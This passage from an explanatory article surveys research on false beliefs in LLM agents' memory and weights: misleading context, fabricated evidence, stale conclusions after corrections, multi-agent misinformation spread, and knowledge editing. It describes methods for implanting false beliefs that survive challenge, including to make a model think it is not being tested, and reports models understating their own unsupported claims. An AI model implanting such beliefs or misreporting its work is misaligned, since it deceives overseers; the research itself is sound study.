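So the measure picks out the more fragile beliefs, although all the facts looked equally secure when the researchers only repeated the question. Accuracy also fell far less than the 66 points in the pilot. This was partly a milder test, with a single piece of interference, but even when more agents gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy on low-scoring facts fell only to 60 per cent. The pilot's accuracy of 33.8 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how models usually respond to misleading context.

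The score would be hard to use on an agent's notes, because someone has to know the right answers to the main question and all the related ones. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose facts that don't change. Without the right answers, an operator could only check whether the agent's beliefs agree with each other. If the assistant has already inferred from "weekly" that a disk failure can destroy seven days' work, its beliefs will agree very well even if "weekly" is wrong.

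### More confident when wrong

In a benchmark from September 2026, the models' confidence was sometimes misleading. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, gave small open models a memory of worked examples, then asked a question for which the obvious lesson from those examples was wrong. For instance, every positive film review in the memory had the tag "[!]", and the model then had to judge a negative review with the same tag. The researchers call this false memory, though the examples themselves could be correct. The error is closer to drawing a wrong lesson from experience than to reading an edited note.

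Researchers tested whether the probability a model assigned to its answer could distinguish sound uses of memory from false ones. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 across mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. It fell below 0.5 on one group of mathematics problems and on the programming tasks, which suggests that the model was usually more confident there when it was wrong.

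One memory linked the word "arriving" with calculating how much time was left. When a new question asked for the travel time instead, the model worked out the correct answer, 8, then continued with the remembered calculation and answered 17. Tran and colleagues report that the model was more confident in such wrong answers than in its right ones. In a programming case, one answer used the version of a function specified in the model's memory, while another went back to an obsolete version. The model's confidence in the two answers was almost identical, at 0.964 and 0.959.

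The researchers had more success with the model's activations. They measured how the activations shift when a new question $q'$ replaces one from the memory:

$$\Delta(q') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h(M_{-i} + q') - h(M_{-i} + q_i)\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the activations just before the answer, and $M_{-i}$ is the memory without its $i$-th example, whose question is $q_i$. The method then checks whether the shift suits the new question. For example, a memory about film reviews should still work for tweets, but the model should change its answer when a tagged review is negative. On the same practical tasks, the method had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.86. It requires access to the activations and specially written questions. It tests how a memory carries over to a new situation, so it wouldn't show whether the server really makes weekly copies.

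### Evidence that somebody made up

Confidence in a falsehood can also rise if the text offers support for it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. GPT-4.1 then fabricated evidence for the claims in three further roles. One drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and the last rewrote it to remove them. Seven models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

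The fabricated evidence raised belief scores by an average of 93.0 per cent. GPT-5's average score rose from 1.94 to 3.91 for the subtlest claims and from 1.19 to 2.86 for the most obvious falsehoods. In 29 per cent of cases, the advice changed from cautious, such as waiting for confirmation, to riskier.

Some of this increase is reasonable, because someone who reads several plausible reports supporting a claim should believe it somewhat more. The models had no way to check the evidence, and human experts judged 89.5 per cent of it credible. The quality of the fabricated evidence also made a large difference. Evidence from an earlier method left GPT-5's score for the subtlest claims at 1.72, slightly lower than with no evidence.

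If the assistant makes up a reason and the system stores it, that reason could have a similar effect in later sessions, though Wan and colleagues didn't test stored notes.

### Asking the agent to rate its own guesses

An operator could have the agent review its claims and mark those that go beyond the evidence, instead of asking it for a confidence figure. Sun, Zhang and Sheng tested this in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) with a benchmark called MirageBench. Twelve models received three facts about an invented user and carried out tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's flat. Each model then sorted the claims in its response into those the facts supported and those they didn't. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, also judged the claims. In a sample of 400, a human agreed with it 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim went beyond the facts.

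The judge found that 35 to 49 per cent of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. Models that reported fewer such claims tended to have more of them by the judge's count. Qwen3-8B's self-reported share was 13.0 per cent, but the judge's figure was 48.7 per cent, the highest of the twelve models. Kimi K2.5's self-reported share was 58.2 per cent, compared with the judge's 43.1 per cent.

The correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, but with only twelve models, the 95 per cent interval was −0.90 to +0.06, so the relationship may be much weaker or absent. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models apply different standards, so a lenient model calls nearly all its guesses reasonable. Either way, a low self-reported figure is a bad reason to choose one model over another.

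Within a single model, the ratings were more useful. They helped identify responses that went further beyond the evidence than was usual for that model, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.83, and above 0.75 for nine of the twelve. An operator could use the ratings to decide which responses to review first.

Self-review wouldn't help much with the edited backup note, though. The assistant's prompt fully supports the answer "weekly", so even a strict review would pass it. Self-review is better suited to catching a guess before the system stores it as a fact.

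The tasks partly explain the high rates, because nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts without inventing something. Claims went too far in 57.8 per cent of cases for the flat and 27.0 per cent for the present. Invented details matter more if they end up in memory. In a small pilot with two invented users, GPT-5.5 stored that one of them had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier entries, so the pilot probably exaggerates the problem.

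### An answer under the model's own name

Models tend to stick with answers they take for their own, which could also lead an agent to stick with a false note written in its voice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then choose again after receiving advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. During the second choice, its first answer was either visible or hidden behind "xx".

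The model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city, yet its confidence (here the probability of the chosen option) rose by about 21 percentage points. When the visible answer was credited to a different model, Gemma changed it in 33.2 per cent of cases, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3 per cent).

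In another version, the cities were fictional and the prompt listed all their latitudes. The model still favoured its own visible answer, so the bias doesn't depend on the facts being in the weights. An agent that works from notes is in a similar position. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a study of 19 models that included memory tasks, also reports that agents may favour their earlier choices.

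Criticism had the opposite effect. If the model starts with probability $P$ that its answer is right, and an adviser who is right with probability $r$ picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

$$P' = \frac{P(1-r)}{P(1-r) + (1-P)\,r}$$

A model that is 80 per cent sure and hears the opposite from an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy should become about 63 per cent sure. But when Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. At that rate, the model in the example would become about 37 per cent sure and switch its answer. Gemma gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. Kumaran and colleagues think that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, though they didn't test this.

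These results suggest that a note saying "I checked the server, and backups run weekly" could be harder to correct than one crediting the same claim to an employee. This is a guess, because the experiments used somewhat older models and showed them an answer from earlier in the same conversation rather than a note from last month. Kwon's agents did work from notes, and they granted requests at mostly the same rate whether or not the note credited its claim to a user.

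A model also doesn't accept everything that appears under its name. Kumaran and colleagues gave a model a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed this planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answer. But the model could check the numbers itself, while the backup assistant can't check the schedule without opening the log.

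### When confidence does move

An agent's confidence does sometimes respond to doubt. Kwon's agents were much more cautious when the note included the word "probably", and they rejected the note's claim when a staff directory contradicted it. The models in Wan and colleagues' tests mostly disbelieved false claims that came without fabricated evidence. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3 sometimes declined to answer when it knew little about the surrounding facts.

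Social pressure can also change an agent's answers, though less predictably. In Xu and colleagues' tests, models changed more answers when the prompt included more dissenting agents. This happened even for high-scoring facts, where Qwen3's accuracy fell from 90 to 80 per cent. On the other hand, Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models privately rate their chances of winning after each round of a debate. Only one side can win, so when both are highly confident, at least one is overconfident, however good its arguments are.

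In all these cases, the model's confidence changed because it had something new to read. The employee can therefore easily shake the assistant's confidence in weekly backups by saying that a colleague thinks they run nightly. But the same remark might also make the assistant abandon a correct note. A line from last night's backup log would be a much better test.

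## Does correcting the record remove the belief?

After the administrator restores "nightly" on Thursday, the assistant gives the right schedule again. But the conclusion it drew from the false note, "a disk failure can destroy up to seven days' work", is still in the store. This memory doesn't contain the word "weekly", so a search for the false claim may miss it. If an employee asks on Friday how much work a disk failure could destroy, the system will probably retrieve the line about seven days because it fits the question best.

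People also go on using information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, studied it with a story about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one withdrew this. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction in such experiments usually makes people rely on the false cause less, but often still more than people who never read about it. Johnson and Seifert found that readers who received the correction immediately made as many inferences from the false cause as those who received it later. This counts against the explanation that readers had already drawn conclusions from the false cause and couldn't find and change them all. That explanation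 fits an agent's memory better than it fits people, because the agent's earlier conclusions are stored as separate lines and somebody has to find them.

### Conclusions that outlive their source

Chae, Luo and colleagues measured the harm from such leftovers in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026). In each of 50 simulated episodes, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts about invented companies, ports and warehouses, six of them false. It answered yes-or-no questions that combined several facts and stored the answers. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, a program checked it and replaced it if it was false.

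Accuracy on 462 test questions was 0.907 when the source had been corrected but the stale conclusion was still in memory. Removing the stale conclusion as well raised accuracy to 0.996, or about 2 wrong answers instead of 43. Replacing the stale conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length gave 0.991, so the harm came from the conclusion's content and not from the extra text.

About nine answers in ten were still right, so a leftover conclusion is far from certain to mislead an agent. The test questions also came only from episodes with at least one stale conclusion, so the average harm over all of an agent's work could be smaller. But the later the program corrected the false facts, the more conclusions the assistant had built on them, and the less it helped to correct only the source.

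The damage was greater in a public benchmark of questions that take several lookups. To find out where a company's founder was born, for example, an agent first has to identify the founder, and it may store the name. If a later update changes the founder, the stored name is wrong. In 38 cases of this kind, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 92.1 per cent correctly when it had stored no intermediate answers and 55.3 per cent when it kept the outdated one. For DeepSeek Flash, the figures were 97.4 and 76.3 per cent. In another 24 cases, the update left the stored answer valid, and keeping it made almost no difference.

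In these tests, the correction was the real-world fact and the earlier version was invented. The models often followed what remained of the earlier version, even though their general knowledge favoured the correction. A model would have no such knowledge to help it with a private matter like one company's backups.

### Which conclusions need repair

The administrator could delete everything the assistant inferred from the false note, but some of it may be true. Suppose the assistant also inferred from "weekly" that "the company meets its insurer's rule of at least one backup a month", and stored that. Nightly backups meet the rule too, so the stored claim is still true.

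Chae and colleagues make this distinction precise. Let $u$ be the corrected fact and $v$ a conclusion in memory with the stored value $y_v$. Let $F_v(X^+)$ be the value that $v$ should have once the correction is in place. Then

$$D(u) = \{v : u \rightsquigarrow v\}, \qquad S(u) = \{v \in D(u) : y_v \neq F_v(X^+)\}$$

The set $D$ contains every conclusion derived from $u$, directly or through other conclusions, and $S$ contains only those that are now wrong. The seven-day figure is in both sets, and the line about the insurer is only in $D$.

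Whether an entry belongs in $S$ depends on what the agent actually stored, not on what it should have stored. If the assistant had misread "weekly" and written that a disk failure would destroy at most one day's work, the correction would make that line true by accident.

In the supply-chain episodes, only about a quarter of the descendants needed repair, partly because the researchers chose rules such as "at least two of these four facts are true", where one fact can change without changing the answer. In the lookup questions, where every step matters, 94 to 100 per cent of the affected intermediate answers changed. The seven-day figure is more like a lookup, because it depends almost entirely on the backup schedule.

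A partial record of which memories led to which conclusions can be enough to find most of the wrong entries. Chae and colleagues had a model note, for each new conclusion, which memories had materially supported it. With five levels of reasoning, following these notes from a corrected memory reached only about half of the conclusions derived from it, but at least 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The model had nearly always noted enough support to guarantee the conclusion, so if that support was unchanged, the conclusion was still true. But the system has to record these links when it writes the conclusion, and in the experiment a program announced every correction. The backup assistant's store has no links, and the administrator doesn't know that the seven-day line exists.

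### Corrections that get lost in rewriting

A correction can also disappear later, when the system rewrites its notes. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested this with 78 questions about facts that change over time, taken from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations. The agent read one session at a time, kept notes of at most 300 characters (two or three sentences), and then answered from the notes alone. GPT-5.4 answered 77 per cent correctly this way, compared with 92 per cent when it had the relevant sessions in its prompt.

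On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68 to 28 per cent as the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48. Allowing longer notes, of about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28 per cent, although every answer changed. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest benefit from the longer notes.

The agents in Patel's examples had lost the fact altogether, though Patel presents the problem as a failure to replace old values with current ones. When someone asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel, when the answer was the suburbs. Asked how many Korean restaurants the user had tried, an agent said the user hadn't mentioned any. The accuracy figures don't separate such cases from those where an agent gives an outdated value as current. Giving an outdated value is more dangerous, because an assistant that says it doesn't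 know the backup schedule at least gives the employee a reason to check.

Frontier models got every question right when updates were explicit, in the form "X is now Y", and the whole history was in the prompt. ChatGPT has also become better at updating outdated context. Patel cites OpenAI's own test, in which the success rate rose from 9.4 per cent in 2024 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

Keeping old values on record would guard against loss and give an agent a chance to notice that a note has changed, but it can also lead to wrong answers. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two ways of storing changing facts. A memory that told the history in running prose led to 79 right answers out of 81, while one that kept each version as a separate dated entry led to 72. The paper attributes the difference to the separate entries showing the model outdated values again as it answered. The gap is only seven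 questions, but it suggests that "weekly, until corrected on Thursday" is a safer record than two lines with different dates.

### New evidence beside the old belief

The STALE benchmark tests two kinds of unannounced change. In the first, a later remark implies a new value for the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the second, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

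Chao and colleagues asked about each case in three ways. They asked directly, for example whether the user still cycles to work. They asked loaded questions based on the old belief, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. Finally, they asked for help, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg. The table shows the share of answers that took the change into account.

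| Question and type of change | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, same fact | 92.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% |
| Direct, related fact | 69.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% |
| Loaded, same fact | 30.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Loaded, related fact | 14.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Request for help, same fact | 71.0% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Request for help, related fact | 55.0% | 23.0% | 17.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the ordinary models, 55.2 per cent. It usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but often went along with the same belief when the question assumed it. A check that only asks the agent about the corrected fact would therefore overstate how well the correction worked. Similarly, the backup assistant may say "nightly" when asked for the schedule, yet still draft the warning when an employee writes, "Since we only back up weekly, draft a warning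 to clients."

The scores for loaded questions may be too harsh. Someone who says that a user rides every day could have newer information than the agent's memory, so accepting the claim isn't always a mistake. Some of the intended inferences are also demanding. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. However, human experts reviewed all 400 scenarios, and GPT-5.4 got only 35 per cent of the direct questions about plain changes right, even though those questions don't have these problems.

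Memory products often had the new evidence but didn't use it. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing products they tested, running on the older GPT-4o mini. For direct questions, its search found the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time, but even then more than half of the answers were wrong. The problem started when LightMem stored the new remark. It found the matching old entry in 60.5 per cent of cases, but classified only 3.3 per cent of these entries as needing an update. The old entry therefore stayed alongside the new one, and for direct questions the search ranked the old one first 88.2 per cent of the time.

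A prototype that checked whether old entries were outdated as soon as new evidence arrived raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. It did worst on requests for help, scoring 32 and 43 per cent, so marking an entry as outdated doesn't ensure that the agent plans accordingly.

### An error that comes back

Some agents keep no separate entries, only a running summary that they rewrite after every step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, describe the update as

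$$p_t = f_\theta(g, p_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the new summary, $g$ the current subtask, $p_{t-1}$ the old summary, $a_{t-1}$ the last action and $o_t$ what the agent now observes. The old summary is an input to the new one, so an error can pass from each version to the next even if nothing outside the summary supports it.

In one recorded run, the agent's summary placed it in a bathroom with a metal pot holding an unknown substance, but its observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The next summary corrected the room but kept the substance in the pot. Over the following updates, the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty, but the false claim stayed. The location also became wrong again, although the agent hadn't left the kitchen. The claim about the pot eventually became vague and then disappeared, without any summary stating that the pot was empty.

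Choi and colleagues chose this run afterwards because it contained such errors, and the agent used a language model with only 3 billion parameters, so the run can't show how common the errors are, particularly in stronger models. But it shows why a single check after a correction may not be enough. If someone had checked the summary just after the right room appeared in it, the location would have seemed corrected. And when a false claim vanishes from a summary, the agent may have learned nothing, so the next misleading remark could bring the claim back.

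### False beliefs that several agents share

When agents talk to each other, the same false belief may be stored in many of their memories. Two studies compare this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s (he died in 2013).

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which other agents argued for a wrong answer. They counted how many initially correct answers became wrong. They also had each model write a short summary of the discussion, then asked the question again in a new conversation with only that summary as background.

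The models differed widely in whether the false answer lasted. GPT-5 lost 27.4 per cent of its right answers straight after a discussion with a group of ordinary agents, but only 3.0 per cent when it answered from a summary of the discussion. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 53.3 per cent straight after the discussion and 49.4 per cent when it answered from the summary. For Llama 3.1 8B, condensing the discussion into a summary raised the loss from 61.7 to 85.1 per cent.

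For groups whose members played roles, such as an expert or a doubter who is later persuaded, the paper gives an even lower figure for GPT-5 after the summary, 1.7 per cent. This doesn't fit its overall error rate of 39.3 per cent on the same test. GPT-5 answered only 17.6 per cent of the questions wrongly on its own, so if it had lost so few right answers, its error rate couldn't have exceeded about 19 per cent. The results for ordinary groups don't have this inconsistency.

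Xu, An and colleagues credit GPT-5 with strong self-correction. A simpler explanation is that most of the persuasive text was no longer in the prompt, and the model knew the answers from its training. That would offer little protection against false beliefs about things the model didn't learn in training.

The second study used such beliefs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, invented 540 false claims about things that don't exist. In most trials, one agent promoted a claim to five others that weren't told to favour it. All the agents could send messages, keep private notes and search a small simulated web. The promoter and any agent that came to accept the claim published articles there, which gave the other agents more evidence for it.

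When the researchers asked the models about the claims directly, the models accepted at most 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds in the network, acceptance ranged from 33.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in one arrangement to 96.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B in another. For most models, changing who could talk to whom made little difference to how far the claims spread. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and within the Qwen family acceptance rose from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 32-billion one.

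It can be reasonable to believe several articles about an unfamiliar product when nothing contradicts them. But some of the claims were impossible, and four Qwen models accepted 82.4 per cent of those on average.

In another test, Yu and colleagues removed the promoter after five rounds and let the others continue for five more. Acceptance changed by at most 0.8 percentage points over those later rounds at any level of plausibility, though they tested only two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is what one would expect, because the articles were still on the web, the notes were still in memory, and nobody had told the agents that the claim was false.

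Sending every agent a correction worked best, but it did not remove all the false beliefs. Without any countermeasure, the agents accepted 84.4 per cent of the claims. The correction lowered this to 27.8 per cent, while articles refuting the claim, published after the promoter had left, lowered it to 57.1 per cent. General precautions from the start did little. Agents still accepted 79.7 per cent of the claims when reminded to think independently, and 83.4 per cent when the genuine web pages were labelled as official. The correction probably did better than the articles partly because every agent received it, whereas an agent had to find a refutation among its search results.

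A false claim can also stay in circulation when fewer agents endorse it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write news articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one version, the source material also included their earlier articles. By the last round, the share of articles containing the complete false claim was 7.29 percentage points higher than in a version without this feedback, but the share endorsing it was 8.33 points lower. The models had turned some assertions into reports of what others said, while keeping the false detail. They kept receiving false accounts throughout the experiment, so it doesn't test correction. Still, a note like "a colleague once said that backups run weekly" could have a similar effect. It keeps the claim available without endorsing it, and Kwon's agents mostly treated an attributed claim like one without attribution.

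Training a model to resist false claims can make it reject correct ones too. Xu, An and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on examples of resisting a group. Before training, the model gave up 99.5 per cent of its right answers when faced with a misleading group with assigned roles; afterwards, it gave up 18.2 per cent. But when the other agents argued for the correct answer, the trained model abandoned 38.5 per cent of the answers it had got right alone, apparently because the others agreed with those answers. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1 per cent, though the model then gave up 21.5 per cent of its right answers to misleading groups.

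### Dropping conclusions that still hold

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found that in several tasks, models did worse when a correction left the right answer unchanged than when it changed the answer. If models simply clung to old beliefs, the reverse should be true. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. Candidate B had priority, and every model chose B. The next message withdrew B's priority and asked the question again. B was still the right choice in half of the cases, because B also had the highest score, while in the rest another candidate had a higher score.

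Formally, the model starts with the evidence $E_0$ and the message withdraws a part $R$ of it, which leaves

$$E_1 = E_0 \setminus R$$

The right answer is whatever follows from $E_1$. Withdrawing "B has priority" removes one reason for choosing B without ruling B out, so the model has to check whether another reason remains.

When ten open models answered without reasoning first, they were right in 93.1 per cent of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 per cent where it should stay the same. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing reasoning tests. The table gives average accuracy after the withdrawal, both when models answered directly and when they first wrote a brief reason.

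| Task | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and scores | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI (keeping track of events) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

With direct answers, bAbI shows the reverse pattern, so models do not always give up answers too easily. The low scores on the two logic tests are also partly due to the tests' difficulty, since the models got only 63.1 and 52.7 per cent right before anything was withdrawn.

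The averages hide large differences between models. In the priority task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in 17.1 per cent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B kept it in 91.1 per cent. All ten models were small or medium-sized, with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

The wording could have caused some of the errors. When a person withdraws B's priority and immediately repeats the question, a listener may well suspect that B is no longer wanted. In some of their written reasons, the models took it that way, excluding B and picking the better of the other two candidates. That would be a misunderstanding of the message rather than a failure to weigh the evidence. The practical harm is the same, since users and administrators will also phrase corrections loosely.

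Asking five models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on the priority task added 44.5 points on that task but only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three. The models may have learned the pattern of one task instead of a general habit of looking for other reasons.

These results complicate the clean-up after Thursday's correction. Besides the seven-day figure, the assistant had stored "advise clients to keep their own copies of the week's orders". Suppose the company's contracts also require clients to keep those copies. Withdrawing "backups run weekly" then removes only one of the two reasons for the advice. The assistant will go on quoting seven days if it keeps everything, but dropping everything connected with the false note will also discard advice that the contracts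 still support.

Few tests examine both mistakes together. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a method for invalidating outdated memories along with the conclusions that rest on them, and tests it on a new benchmark that covers both mistakes. In each of the benchmark's 100 cases, new evidence undermines one memory, a second that rests on it, and a third that rests on the second. Each case also includes a related memory that is still valid and another that merely resembles the outdated one, so an agent can't succeed by deleting everything similar.

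## Does changing the model's weights replace a belief more thoroughly?

The seven-day figure survived Thursday's correction because it was a separate line in a file. A model's weights don't store knowledge as separate lines, so changing a fact there might also change whatever depends on it. Researchers call changing facts in the weights knowledge editing. Developers want to use it to update facts without training a new model, and safety researchers want to use it to implant false beliefs, for example to convince a model that nobody is testing it. A company is unlikely to edit a model's weights to correct one backup schedule, but a memory system that periodically trains its notes into the weights would make such edits routinely.

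### Overwriting one fact

ROME, a method from 2022, treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marie Curie", "discovered" and "radium". To find where the model stores the fact, the method garbles the subject so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer comes back. It then changes the weights $W$ of one feed-forward layer (a part of the network that processes each word separately). ROME treats this layer as a lookup table, in which a pattern $k$ for the subject retrieves a pattern $v$ that leads to the object. The new weights $\hat W$ have to satisfy

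$$\hat W k = v^*$$

where $v^*$ leads to a different object, such as "krypton", and the other entries should change as little as possible. MEMIT, which followed in 2023, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

Both methods are very good at changing the answer to the edited question, but the change often fails to reach related facts. If an edit made Lyon the capital of France, for example, a consistent model would also place the ministries and embassies there. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) suggest in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that this failure occurs because the edit suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

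They tested this by trying to undo edits without giving the model any new information. Their tool was a mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros that switches off some of the edited weights:

$$\hat W \odot K$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry in the grid. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to make the old answers more likely than the new ones while removing few weights and otherwise disturbing the model little. They did this for both methods in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The masks removed 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the weights in an edited layer. For 68 to 82 per cent of edits not used in training, the masks made the old answer more likely than the new one again.

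So most of the old facts were still there. The new edits involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training edits, though, so the mask may work less well on others. Holmov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer produced a signal about 35 times as strong as usual, and later layers attended to it so heavily that the model no longer gave the old answer. The later feed-forward layers went on processing the old fact much as before. This would explain why related facts don't change, since a question about embassies may reach the old knowledge by another route. But the researchers didn't test this by asking the models related questions.

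### Models that write one answer and choose another

Newer editing methods have a similar problem. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three of them (AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit) to change 1,000 answers in Llama 3 8B. They first checked whether the model wrote the new answer when asked. Then they showed it the old and new answers side by side and told it to choose one based on its own memories. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it.

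They also edited the same facts twice more. The second round replaced the new answers with false ones, and the third restored the first round's answers. The table shows how often the model gave the latest round's target answer.

| Model | Writes it, round 1 | Chooses it, round 1 | Chooses it, round 2 | Chooses it, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
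| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit changed what the model wrote far more than what it chose. AlphaEdit changed both, so surface compliance isn't a fault of every editor, but the model's scores on general tests fell as the number of AlphaEdit edits grew.

Gu and colleagues conclude from the third round that repeated edits leave residues which permanently make a belief harder to restore. AlphaEdit's drop from 79.4 to 56.8 per cent is large enough to take seriously. UltraEdit's three-point drop is weak evidence, since that method had hardly changed the model's choices in the first place. "Permanently" is also too strong a claim after only three rounds. And by the third round the model had received three times as many edits as after the first, and edits damage it anyway, at least with AlphaEdit. A control group with the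 same number of edits to unrelated facts would have shown how much of the drop came from the conflict between old and new answers.

The prompt had a stronger effect than any of the edits. The unedited model chose the new answer 88.5 per cent of the time after reading a passage that supported it. The AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9 per cent of the time after reading a passage that supported the old one. One outdated note in an agent's external memory could therefore override an edit to its weights.

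An operator might prefer to remove only the bad edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reports that an edit can be removed while largely preserving the others, and that removing one is easier than removing many at once. When the other edits were unknown, the alternative of editing the fact back to its old value was more likely to damage them.

### Three tests of belief depth

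Asking a model to choose between two answers is still a fairly direct way to question it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines belief depth, meaning whether a model treats an implanted claim like something it really learned. The paper tests whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model's activations represent it like real knowledge.

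They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Each came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **AlphaEdit.** The researchers broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited those into the weights.
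- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treated the claim as true. The researchers then trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, it tended to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.

In the first test, the model did tasks that depended on the claim only indirectly. For the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents generally used the false temperature. AlphaEdit models mostly didn't, and they often picked up one aspect of a claim without its consequences.

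AlphaEdit did well in one study and badly in the other, probably because Gu and colleagues asked for the edited fact itself, while Slocum and colleagues asked about things that follow from it. The comparison also somewhat favoured synthetic documents, which spelled out the claim and its background thousands of times, while AlphaEdit had only a list of sentences.

Prompting and training produced different results in the second test. The researchers told the models that somebody had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text based on the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it. Some of the trained models tried to persuade the other model, citing supporting details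 from the documents.

More time to think didn't help either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and its belief in them hardly changed when it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F. The model rarely reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning, whether that position was true or false.

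For the third test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple program that classifies statements as true or false from the model's activations, on 200 general-knowledge questions. With both prompting and synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Passing this test is limited evidence of a deeply held belief, because the prompted models passed it but gave up the claim in debate. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that a conversation alone could reverse an internal marker of truth.

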